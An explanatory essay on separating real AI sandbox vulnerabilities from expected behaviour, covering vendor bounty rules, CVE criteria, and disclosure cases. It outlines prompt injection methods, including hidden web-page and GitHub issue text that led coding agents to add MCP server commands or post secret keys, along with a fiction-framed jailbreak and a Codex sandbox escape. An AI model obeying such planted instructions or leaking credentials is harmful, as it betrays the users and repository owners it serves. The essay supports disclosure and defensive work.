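# Telling real AI security vulnerabilities from expected sandbox behavior in public disclosures

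## How AI sandboxes work and how a vulnerability report is judged

Many AI chatbots can run programs as well as write text. If a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, for example, the model can write a short program to draw it, which then runs on the vendor's computers. Since users can ask for almost any program, vendors run this code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the code from reaching other systems or other people's data. Sandboxes sometimes fail. Security researchers who think they have found a flaw report it to the vendor, while other people post what they saw straight to social media.

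Such a post might read, "The chatbot gave me a shell and showed me its files." A shell is a program that passes typed commands to the operating system, so the claim sounds like a break-in. But a screenshot can look the same in three different cases. It may show a break-in, if the files belong to another customer or to the vendor. It may show a feature, because some products give the model a shell on purpose, and the files may be the ones the user uploaded a minute earlier. Or the shell and files may not exist, because a language model can write a convincing list of files without running a single command. The late-2024 rules of Microsoft's AI bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws) exclude cases where "the model pretends to run arbitrary code".

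### From request to result

The usual name for the feature that runs the code is a code interpreter. In Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, a request goes through these steps:

1. The user sends a question, with any files it concerns.
2. The model decides whether running code would help. Simple arithmetic gets a direct answer, while a data analysis gets a program.
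3. The model writes a command or a program.
4. Anthropic's servers run it in a container, an isolated set of processes and files on a larger machine, the host.
5. The output goes back to the model: whatever the program printed, any error messages, and a number that marks success or failure.
6. The model writes its answer and attaches any files it made.

The middle steps can repeat. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, a model whose program fails can rewrite it and run it again until it works. Developers who use Anthropic's service also get the commands and their results in blocks separate from the model's prose.

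Inside the container, a user can run shell commands and create, open and edit files through the model. Anthropic publishes, as an example of normal use, a sample response in which the model lists a folder, gets the names, sizes and dates of two files, and then opens a settings file, config.json. A screenshot that looks alarming may show no more than this. OpenAI also discards the container's contents after 20 minutes without use, so a user who deletes everything in it destroys only what OpenAI would have discarded anyway.

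Some of what a user can see in a sandbox looks more private than it is. Park examined ChatGPT's sandbox in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, and found a container running Debian, a common version of Linux. A small web server inside the container receives files and code from OpenAI's main servers and sends back results. A second program, Jupyter, runs the Python code, and the user's files are stored in a folder named /mnt/data. Park got the list of running programs through an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT. Outsiders can learn something from those names about how OpenAI built the product, but the programs are part of the sandbox.

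Several layers lie outside the container, and a serious report has to show that code reached one of them.

The nearest is the host, which may serve other customers at the same time. Anthropic promises "full isolation from host system and other containers". How hard that isolation is to break depends partly on how it is built. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas a virtual machine has its own. A product described as a container may use either one. OpenAI, for example, describes its container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine".

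Sandboxes also differ in network access. Anthropic's code execution tool has no internet access. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for AI agents allow outbound access by default, though the customer can block it or restrict it to a list of up to 100 named hosts. Code that fetches a web page has therefore broken a documented rule in Anthropic's tool, but the same behavior is routine in OpenAI's sandboxes under the default settings.

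Other users' sessions are another layer. OpenAI gives each session in its hosted sandboxes a separate workspace, and Anthropic ties each container to the workspace of the customer who made the request. The vendor's own systems are a further layer, which includes the servers that carry messages between the model and the container, internal code and credentials, and the model itself. Because the model runs outside the container, "its files" is a misleading name for what the user saw. OpenAI also tells developers to store real passwords and keys outside the sandbox, since code the model writes can read any setting inside it.

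### What makes a flaw a vulnerability

The most widely shared definition of a vulnerability comes from the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) of the CVE Program, which runs the public, numbered catalog of known vulnerabilities. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. Behavior with no effect on security should not count. Examples of such an effect are an attacker gaining access or a service becoming less available to its users.

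The three properties are easier to grasp from examples, and Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, an older guide from the years of Windows Vista, has one on each side of the line for all of them:

- Confidentiality limits information to the people authorized to have it. A website that lets a visitor read a private file fails on this count. A website that reveals only where the file is stored does not, although the location may help with a later attack.
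- Integrity is the trustworthiness of data and systems. If an ordinary user can change the permissions on any file, the product has a vulnerability. If an administrator can, it has none, since administrators already hold that power.
- Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. An attacker who can crash a server has found a vulnerability, whereas one who swamps it with a huge number of legitimate requests has not, as long as the operator keeps control of the machine.

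Microsoft has since adopted a definition from the CVE Program's rules, built on the same three properties.

The three properties alone don't settle the administrator example, because they don't specify who is allowed to do what. That depends on the product's security boundaries, which are the lines between parties or systems that its vendor commits to enforcing. Microsoft publishes a list of them for Windows. A program in an app sandbox must not access data outside it, one user must not read another's files, and one virtual machine must not reach into another. Microsoft also lists things that people mistake for boundaries, including ordinary Windows Server containers, and advises customers who share a machine with potentially hostile strangers to use a stronger kind of container. When a report says that code read a file, a reader needs to know the relevant boundary to judge whether the code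 was allowed to read it.

The definition also requires the attacker and the victim to be different people. A user who persuades a model to delete the user's own spreadsheet has not attacked anyone else. For this reason, Microsoft's AI bounty rules exclude attacks that affect only the attacker. Vendors list other exclusions as well.

In the post about the shell, these tests could give different answers for the same command. Listing files breaches confidentiality if the list includes a stranger's tax return, but not if it shows only the user's own uploads. A program that crashes the user's container harms only that session, while one that crashes the host may cut off other customers and so harm availability.

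### From report to verdict

People who believe they have found a vulnerability usually report it to the vendor privately before publishing. The vendor then triages the report, making a first assessment of whether it is real, covered by the rules, new and serious. The current official guide to this process is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The guide recommends that vendors acknowledge a report within a fixed time, such as two to three business days, and keep reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may undervalue or accidentally disclose them.

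Next, someone at the vendor, or at a bounty platform that handles reports for the vendor, tries to reproduce the flaw. Microsoft's AI rules require clear, reproducible steps and ask for the conversation ID. They also explain that a researcher can prove a breach between accounts without reading a stranger's data by opening a few test accounts and using one to get into another. A screenshot with no steps is likely to stall at this point. On HackerOne, one of the large platforms, a report that lacks the information to reproduce the flaw goes into a "needs more info" state and closes automatically after 30 days there, according to the platform's guide to verdicts, *Report States*.

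Programs also check scope early. According to *Submission states & close reasons*, from the platform Intigriti, the triage team reproduces the flaw and checks it against the program's scope before passing it on. An "out of scope" report is one that the program's rules exclude, but the flaw may still be harmful. Under *HackerOne Process*, in the internal handbook of the software company GitLab, engineers first decide whether a report is out of scope, a feature, informative or a duplicate. They calculate a severity score only for valid reports that are in scope. A rejected report may therefore never get a score, so readers can infer little from a missing score about how serious the problem was.

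Most reports are then closed with one of a few labels. HackerOne also attaches points to these labels, and the points raise or lower a researcher's reputation on the platform.

| Label | Meaning | Points at HackerOne |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has dealt with the vulnerability | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action; often an out-of-scope report, a known issue or an accepted risk | 0 |
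| Duplicate | Someone reported the issue earlier, or the vendor already knew | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue and demonstrates no effect on security | −5 |
| Won't fix | The vendor accepts the risk and leaves the product as it is | Not a HackerOne label |

A vendor that closes a report as informative accepts the facts in it but declines to act on them, so public claims that the vendor "admitted it" or "rejected it" are both partly right. Bugcrowd, another platform, used to label such reports "won't fix" but changed the label to "informational". Bugcrowd's *The Informational Revolution* explains the change using a report about the company's own website. Researchers could link to any site from their public profiles, which looked like an invitation to spammers. Bugcrowd had already limited the abuse by other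 means and considered the feature to be working as intended, so "won't fix" implied a defect where it saw none. The new label is also ambiguous, because Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* defines an informational report as a "valid" submission in the "rejected" category. Bugv's *Report Status* still uses "won't fix" for a report with minimal impact and an acceptable risk.

Even the meaning of "triaged" varies between platforms. HackerOne uses it for a report that someone has validated and passed on for repair, while Bugcrowd uses it for one that may be valid and needs another look.

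If the report is valid, the vendor develops a fix. CISA recommends that the vendor also search the product for other flaws of the same class and share the fix with the researcher, who can check that it works. The two sides then agree on a publication date. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, resolved reports are published by default within 30 days once either side asks for disclosure, unless one of them objects. This default doesn't cover reports closed as informative, duplicate or not applicable, so the public is more likely to hear about those from a disappointed researcher.

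A published vulnerability often gets a CVE number. Its CVE record must name at least one affected product and, if known, the type or cause of the flaw. The record should also list the versions that contain a fix. A CVE number shows that an organization authorized to assign these numbers, often the vendor itself, judged that a vulnerability exists, though others may dispute that judgment. The number alone does not show how serious the flaw is.

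CVSS rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the factors behind a version 4 score: whether the attacker can strike over a network or needs physical access, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether the victim must do anything. The analyst then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for systems beyond it. An escape from a container to its host would affect the second set of ratings, while a flaw whose effects stay inside the container would leave all three of those ratings at none. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk. A flaw can therefore score 9.8 even in a product nobody uses.

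### Jailbreak, prompt injection and sandbox escape

Public claims about "hacked" chatbots often run together three events with different victims.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, after a model refuses to write working malware, the user might ask for a scene in a novel where a character types out the full program. If the model complies, its training has failed, but the jailbreak has not exposed anyone else's data, and the code interpreter may not have run at all.

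In prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model then acts for the attacker and against its user. Willison, the software developer who named the attack, has pointed to about the simplest version, in which a user asks for help with a web page and a line on that page tells the AI to download a file and launch it. Willison (2024) objected that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and proposed that an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application has joined untrusted text to its developer's trusted instructions.

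In a sandbox escape, code in the sandbox reaches a system, network or data that the sandbox was supposed to block. For example, a user might have the model run a program that exploits a bug in the container software and reads files on the host. An escape does not require bypassing a model's refusal or hiding instructions in its input, but it can involve either. Instructions hidden in a spreadsheet could cause the model to run the program that breaks out.

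Vendors treat reports of traditional security flaws, prompt injection and jailbreaking very differently. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Where policies took a position, 91% accepted flaws defined by traditional security goals, the group where sandbox escapes most naturally belong. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% and jailbreaking in 27%.

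## The vendors' case: a vulnerability must cross a promised boundary

Remote code execution, in which an outsider can run any program on a company's server, is about the worst flaw an ordinary website can have. A code interpreter gives every customer this ability by design. Evidence that would prove a break-in on the website, such as a list of the server's files, therefore proves only that the code interpreter works.

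Vendors count sandbox behavior as a vulnerability only if it crosses a boundary they promised to enforce. They expect hostile commands inside the sandbox, since models make mistakes and some users will attack the machine on purpose. They promise that those commands won't reach anything outside, so a report that shows no way out gives their engineers nothing to repair. They could prevent the reported behavior only by refusing to run users' code, which would remove the product. Cloud computing already follows the same rule. A customer who rents a virtual server gets root access, meaning full administrative control of its operating system, and this is not considered a break-in unless the customer reaches the underlying machine or another customer's server.

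Some attacks harm people without leaving the sandbox. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a spreadsheet, and an accountant uploads it to a chatbot along with the company's books. If the model follows the instructions and changes figures in the books, the attacker has damaged someone else's data even though the code stayed inside the sandbox. Vendors therefore hold that a report must show either that code reached something outside the sandbox or that an attacker could harm someone else.

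### The rules at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

OpenAI has put the first part most bluntly, in a bug bounty rule that Willison quoted in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* in November 2024: "Code execution from within our sandboxed Python code interpreter is out of scope". OpenAI called this "an intended product feature". Researchers who thought they had run code outside the sandbox had to include the output of a command that identifies the machine. Willison found the bounty rules a much more useful description of the code interpreter than OpenAI's official documentation. That is awkward for the vendors' argument, because customers can hardly rely on a boundary they have to look for in bug bounty rules.

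OpenAI set a similar test for what its models write. Its 2023 rules, as TechTarget reported, offered no reward for the content of prompts and responses unless it had "an additional directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service". A convincing list of passwords from a chatbot would not qualify unless at least one of them worked. OpenAI runs a separate Safety Bug Bounty for some other kinds of harm.

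Microsoft puts more weight on the victim. Its late-2024 rules excluded prompt injection if the resulting decisions affected only the attacker, or if only the attacker saw the resulting content. The April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* is slightly stricter, excluding prompt injection with no "security impact on users other than the attacker". If an injection made Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, show the attacker's colleague a harmless sentence, the new wording would exclude it, but the old rules would not have, because someone else saw the result. Read literally, the new wording also excludes an injection that harms Microsoft but no user. Microsoft probably doesn't intend that, because the same program pays up to $20,000 for tricking one of Microsoft's servers into sending requests for an attacker.

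Microsoft has kept its exclusion for models that pretend to run code almost word for word, but it has broadened a related one. In 2024 it excluded cases where a model "supposedly" leaked its system prompt, the vendor's hidden instructions to the model. The 2026 rules exclude any attack meant to leak the system prompt, whether or not the leak is real.

The awards show the same preference for conventional security flaws. In late 2024 the program listed three types of flaw, all specific to AI, and each could earn up to $30,000. By April 2026 it listed 14, most of them familiar from web security. Code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run their code, could still earn $30,000, but the top award for "inference manipulation", or steering a model's responses, had fallen to $8,000.

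On October 20, 2026, Microsoft began assessing bounty reports as Complete or Not Complete (Microsoft, 2026). A complete report must identify the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker could accomplish and what it would affect. A screenshot of a shell doesn't provide any of this information. Microsoft may pay more for complete reports, but it judges severity separately, and a complete report may still be ineligible for a bounty.

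Google also centered its 2023 criteria on a victim. It accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or property. It excluded jailbreaks and false statements that users produced in their own sessions. A leaked system prompt counted only if it contained sensitive information, and a stolen model only if the thief got its exact architecture or weights (the numbers it learns in training). Google also rejected reports of harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools.

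In October 2025 Google moved these reports into a dedicated AI program. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", all of which Google described as content problems that a bounty is the wrong way to handle. But the top award, $20,000 before any bonus, goes to attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that the program covers flaws in which interaction with a language model is an integral part. Google now appears to sort reports by result rather than technique, so an injection that deletes a victim's email seems to qualify as an attack on the account.

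Google also requires reporters to verify their findings and show a clear threat within the program's scope. Google says in its 2026 review of the program, *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, that the new rules gave researchers more clarity about scope and awards.

### What 264 vendors accept and exclude

Three large companies may not be typical. The broadest evidence comes from a study that Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They took vendors from nine AI product categories published by Gartner, a market research company, and merged duplicates, leaving 264. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in the standard files where websites list a security contact, on the large bounty platforms, and in web search results, then checked the vendors' own sites.

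The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36% of the sample. About 40% ran a bounty program, and 16% accepted reports under a published policy but paid nothing. The rest offered little more than a contact address.

The 18% of vendors whose policies addressed AI security come to only 48, and the findings on scope rest on them. The researchers searched the policies for AI terms and divided the relevant passages into 422 units, each with one idea. Two of them independently labeled a random sample of 100 units. Their agreement was strong: Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, came to 0.816, where 1 is perfect. One researcher then labeled the rest. The policies contained 140 mentions of particular types of flaw, each either accepted or excluded. These are the counts for eight of the 18 types:

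| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are based on small counts. The 91% acceptance rate for flaws defined by traditional security goals comes from 29 of 32 mentions across six types, and one policy can supply several mentions. If one vendor changed its position on hallucination, that rate would move by 14 points. Piao and colleagues also give two different rates in their text for hallucination (17% and 14%) and for harmful output (45% and 42%). The table uses shares calculated from their counts.

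Even so, the pattern fits the vendors' case. No vendor excluded data access or authorization flaws, which let someone read or do what they have no right to. Vendors far more often excluded techniques, such as jailbreaking, and kinds of bad output. None of the 18 types is specifically about code in a sandbox, so the study can't show how many vendors share OpenAI's rule. One policy it quotes accepts flaws that could "break out of sandboxed interpreters".

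Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons that vendors gave for excluding AI flaws:

- **No shown impact (eight vendors).** Asana, which makes project management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- **Expected behavior (seven).** The travel company Skyscanner describes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".
- **Not reproducible (five).** Meta excludes results that "cannot consistently be reproduced".
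- **Low risk (four).** GitHub, the code-hosting company, accepts some low risks as the price of a more usable product.
- **Cannot be patched (two).** OpenAI argues that problems with a model "cannot be fixed directly".

Only the first three of the five reasons support the claim that a report has not established a vulnerability. A vendor that accepts a low risk concedes that the risk exists, and a flaw that nobody can patch may still hurt people. A reader who knows only that a vendor ruled a report out of scope can't tell which kind of reason applied.

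The count for expected behavior also supports the sandbox argument less than it might seem to. It includes only seven of the 48 vendors, and Skyscanner's phrase describes how language models behave, not where code can reach.

### Can a vendor define a flaw away?

With a clear scope, researchers can largely predict whether a report will qualify before they spend a week on it. If a user gets a chatbot to list the programs running in its own sandbox, OpenAI's rule excludes this as a feature, and Microsoft and Google would find no victim. If hidden instructions in a shared document wipe a colleague's files, there is a victim, and the report has a real chance at Microsoft or Google. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks newcomers to read the scope and the list of ineligible findings, and to build a working demonstration, before they submit anything.

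Vendors can change which reports they accept, though. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, and more than half concerned scope or eligibility. Changes to what a program accepts outnumbered changes to what it excludes by two to one.

A more serious objection is that the vendor decides which vulnerabilities are in scope. Microsoft's late-2024 AI rules excluded vulnerabilities that the company addressed by updating documentation, "without change to product code or function". Its April 2026 Copilot rules no longer include that line. But Microsoft used nearly the same wording in a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version. That bounty ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026, for participants in a hacking event.

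Suppose a vendor's documentation promises that a sandbox has no internet access, and a researcher finds a gap. The vendor can close the gap or delete the promise. If it deletes the promise, customers who relied on that promise are as exposed as before, and under a rule like Microsoft's the researcher would typically earn nothing. A dispute over a network gap in an Amazon Web Services sandbox also raised the question of who decides where the boundary lies. The vendors' argument holds only if they judge a report against the promise as it stood when the researcher ran the test.

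Some exclusions don't depend on a boundary. Tripadvisor's policy is that "Attacks against our artificial intelligence systems are ineligible". Read literally, that covers using the company's AI to steal another customer's data, which would be a vulnerability by any of the vendors' tests. Nubank, a bank, excludes reports about applications built on language models but calls the exclusion temporary. Microsoft usually excludes patterns of flaws for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", so it may decline to pay for a flaw because it already considers the problem serious enough to work on.

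Vendors reply that a scope list governs payment, not whether a flaw gets fixed. Their rules partly support this. Microsoft reviews every submission case by case, and a report outside the Copilot program may still earn an award under the company's general policy. If an unpaid report leads to a fix, the researcher may still get public credit. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE numbers also separates credit from payment.

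Microsoft has also started paying for some research outside the scope of its traditional programs, a change called "In Scope By Default". ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* cites this change as one reason the company's awards passed $20 million in a year, shared among 562 researchers. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* describes the expansion as covering all of Microsoft's products and third-party code.

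Piao and colleagues found that Cursor, a coding tool, had patched a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its AI agent, even though Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws.

The vendors are right that calling a report "out of scope" doesn't settle whether the flaw exists. Their reply is less convincing as an assurance that the flaw will be fixed. Cursor is one example, and Microsoft's award totals don't show how many unpaid reports led to a fix. Where engineers score only in-scope reports, as at GitLab, nobody may ever measure how much harm an excluded flaw could do. Microsoft also reserves the right to reject submissions at its "sole discretion". Researchers have nowhere to send a report at the 96 vendors with no reporting channel.

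Under Google's rules, a feature can work as designed and still need changes. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and call for safeguards. One of Google's examples is a feature that lets people import their contacts into an app to see which friends already use it. Without a limit on the number of lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a large database of the app's users. Google would treat the missing limit as an abuse risk, and its awards for abuse risks went up to $13,337.

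## The researchers' case: intended behavior can still be a vulnerability

Cursor's AI agent can open files outside the programmer's current project without asking first. In response to a forum thread requesting a restriction, the company said that this was "the current behavior by design" and that its security documentation described it. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) quoted the reply as an example of AI projects "passing the buck on security".

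Researchers who share this complaint usually accept that the product works as its makers intended. They argue that intention is the wrong test, because an attacker who wants a programmer's passwords will use any bug or feature that reaches them. If a vendor accepts that it has a flaw, it can fix the flaw in an update, but if it answers "by design", the product stays as it is and users have to protect themselves from a risk that many of them have never heard of.

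The rules for CVE numbers give this argument some support. Violations of even an implicit policy count, so a vendor's written promises aren't the only standard. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since August 25, 2026, also treat some design choices as vulnerabilities. An organization that assigns CVE numbers should count a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or causes surprising or poorly documented security behavior. It may make an exception for a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. Cursor's documentation doesn't by itself make a default widely known.

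### How the Model Context Protocol starts programs

A much bigger argument over the words "by design" began in April 2026. It concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools such as databases and file storage. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to the news article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

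In MCP, the application that uses the model is the client, and the tool is a server. The server is often just a small program on the same computer as the client. MCP's method for connecting to such a program is called stdio, short for standard input and output, and works as follows:

1. A configuration gives a command that starts the server, along with any arguments.
2. The client hands the command to an MCP software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that developers build into their applications.
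3. The SDK tells the operating system to run the command, usually with the client's own privileges.
4. The client and the new program exchange messages.

If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the last step fails and the client gets an error. By then the operating system has already run the command.

*The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a report from the software security company OX Security, describes this as a critical flaw in MCP's design. Whether it is one depends on who chooses the command. Programmers working on their own laptops choose the command and could have typed it directly, so stdio gives them no new power. MCP's maintainers rely on this assumption. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the client and the server have to trust each other, since a client fully controls any server it starts and a malicious server can already run code once someone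 starts it. The policy warns that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox".

The danger comes when someone else can choose the command. *How Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution*, by Cantina, another security company, lists three requirements for an attack. The application must accept a command from its configuration, untrusted text must be able to reach that configuration, and the application must run the resulting command with privileges useful to an attacker.

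OX found many products that met all of these conditions. IBM's LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let visitors add an MCP server through its web interface without logging in, and OX counted more than 915 LangFlow installations reachable from the internet. Letta AI, which hosts AI agents, didn't offer stdio as a connection method on its website, but its servers still accepted it. OX ran commands on Letta's production servers by altering a request on its way there. OX also submitted a malicious test entry to 11 public directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

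The attack on Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent, used prompt injection. Instructions hidden on a web page made the agent add an entry to the file that lists the user's MCP servers, and Windsurf immediately ran the command in that entry. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although in its own account the victim first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it. OX also lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but an attack on any of those needs some further action by the user.

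OX put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are a better measure of how far the code has spread than of how many people an outsider could attack. A developer who writes a fixed command into an application adds to the downloads but doesn't give outsiders a way to attack it. The six live platforms on which OX ran commands are firmer evidence of the danger, as are the CVE numbers. OX's table of CVEs covers ten products, with one number listed twice, and marks only three of the ten as patched.

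Anthropic told OX that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*. That is a reasonable answer for a code editor that shows the user a proposed configuration change and waits for approval. It doesn't fit Windsurf, which by OX's account never showed the user what would change. It fits LangFlow and Letta even less, because there the attacker submitted the command and the victim had nothing to approve. Anthropic also told OX that developers were responsible for checking the input, and it later updated its security guidance to advise caution with stdio.

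### Should the component or the application change?

A better defense of Anthropic than user permission is that the application should check the commands. A component built to start programs has to start them, and the SDK receives each command as text that doesn't show whether the computer's owner or a stranger wrote it. The application has information about where the text came from.

*If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* (Hirschberg, 2026) develops this argument. Hirschberg, the chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, accepts that the individual products had real bugs, but points out that many programming tools run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, which also runs the Python code in ChatGPT's sandbox, has done so since about 2015. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, runs scripts called hooks at certain moments, and nobody calls that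 a vulnerability. In 2024, however, researchers found that a malicious repository could add its own script to the hooks while a user was downloading it. The hooks still worked as intended, but the flaw let a stranger write one, and it got a CVE number and a severity score of 9.0.

Two other facts support the defenders. GitHub's MCP installation withstood OX's tests, according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, so an application can use MCP safely. The CVE rules also cover products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. Each vulnerable product gets its own CVE number if that functionality or specification can be used securely, and the shared cause gets a single number only if it can't. A fixed command is a secure way to use stdio, so OX's separate CVEs for separate products follow the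 rule.

So the defenders are right about where the bug is when a web service passes a stranger's text into a command. Their argument is a much weaker reason to leave the SDK alone, because OX's proposals would still let it run programs. OX suggested that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users pick from the list. Alternatively, developers who wanted to allow any command would have to turn on a setting whose name marked it as unsafe. Either change would make it harder to use the feature dangerously by accident. OX says the SDK currently doesn't warn developers who pass user input straight through.

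Leaving the job to each application has also worked badly. The developers of Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, knew about the risk, allowed only certain commands and stripped out special characters. OX got around this in one step, because one of the allowed commands can run other commands. The list of permitted commands that OX proposes for the SDK would fail in the same way unless it also specified their arguments.

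Hirschberg acknowledges a gap in the comparison with older tools. Those tools were built on the assumption that a person looks at a configuration file before the computer acts on it, but an AI agent can now write the file itself, on instructions from a web page or a bug report that the user never read. Attackers have also exploited features of the kind Hirschberg cites to show that MCP is ordinary. By Hirschberg's own account, North Korean hackers running fake job interviews have used a VS Code feature that runs commands when a programmer opens a folder, and in 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm spread through more than 795 software packages by using a feature that runs scripts during installation.

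Hirschberg suggests borrowing a safeguard from direnv, a tool that asks for approval again whenever its configuration file changes. According to Cantina, MCP's own guidance already requires something similar of applications that offer one-click installation of a local server. They must show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval. The two sides therefore agree more about the remedy than about whether to call the behavior a "vulnerability". They mostly disagree about whether the safeguard belongs in the shared code, where every developer would get it, or in each application.

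### Three coding agents in GitHub Actions

A vendor that makes the application itself can't leave the problem for another developer to fix. On April 15, 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three such applications, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped develop the attack.

All three are AI agents that run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when something happens in a code repository. When someone proposes a change, for example, an agent can review it for security problems. The agent has to read the proposal, which on a public project may come from a stranger. It can also run commands, and its environment holds secret keys for the AI service and the repository. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's report, describes how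 an outsider can use prompt injection to get the agent to find the keys and post them on GitHub, where the outsider can collect them without needing a server.

The vendors' responses, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, varied:

| Agent | Where the instructions were | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a proposed change | $100 | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one command |
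| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue (a bug report or request) | $1,337 | Added protective instructions for the model |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

These attacks meet the vendors' own criteria for a vulnerability, described in the previous section, because the attacker is an outsider, the victim is the repository's owner, and the stolen keys are real. All three companies confirmed the findings, but Guan argues that none fixed the cause, which is that an agent reading strangers' text has access to both powerful tools and secrets. Google left its agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked a single command instead of allowing only the commands a security review needs. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different instructions, but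 had not tried to fully defeat the fix.

According to Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, the companies also issued no CVE numbers or public advisories and did not notify people running older versions. Many organizations decide what to update by checking their software against the CVE catalog, so a fix without a number is easy to miss. Under the CVE Program's current rules, the responsible organization should publish a flaw and give it a number if people other than the vendor need to act on it or assess the risk, even if there is no fix. The case for a number seems strongest for Anthropic's agent, because a specific change separates older versions from newer ones. The case is harder to make for GitHub's agent, because a general limitation of AI agents might never have a fixed version.

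Anthropic could not have assigned the number itself. It became an authorized issuer only on July 28, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). But it could have asked another issuer, as the MCP project does with GitHub.

Fewer repositories were exposed than the popularity of the three agents might suggest. The news article *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub by default withholds secrets from some automated runs triggered when an outsider proposes a change from a separate copy of the repository. That default applies only to proposed changes, but the attacks on Google's and GitHub's agents used issues. The Copilot attack also required someone on the project to assign the attacker's issue to the agent by hand.

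### What a researcher can do after a rejection

Sometimes a vendor confirms a researcher's finding but still rejects the report. On February 24, 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's vulnerability disclosure program, reported a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a user had Codex process a repository containing malicious JavaScript, the code could escape the sandbox and run with the user's privileges. This was a sandbox escape in the full sense, with an attacker and a separate victim.

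Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026, ZDI-26-305) gives the timeline of the disclosure. OpenAI asked for clarification in March and said on April 6 that it had reproduced the behavior. On April 13 it rejected the report as out of scope for its bug bounty. The Zero Day Initiative replied the same day that it did not accept bounties and only wanted to know when a fix would come. OpenAI then said the flaw was not in the "default Codex product surface". The Zero Day Initiative published its advisory on April 28 with no fix available and advised users to restrict their use of Codex.

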